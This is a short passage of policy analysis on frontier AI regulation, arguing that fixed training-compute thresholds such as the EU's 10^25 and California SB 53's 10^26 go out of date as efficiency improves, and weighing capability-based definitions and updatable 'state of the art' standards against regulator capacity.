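Rules that contain fixed numbers go out of date fastest. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers could match a model that had taken 10²⁶ calculations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and California's law would not cover a model trained with that amount, even if it was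 equally dangerous. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh avoid this problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, but then someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply, whereas a developer can work out the number of calculations before training starts.

A legislature can use the number to decide whom to examine and define the standard of safety by something easier to update. The EU's "state of the art" requirement does this, and so does the British committee's proposal to require a new assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. This approach gives companies less certainty and the regulator more discretion. The regulator will also need enough skilled staff to argue with developers about what the state of the art is, which would be difficult for the American centre on $10 million a year.
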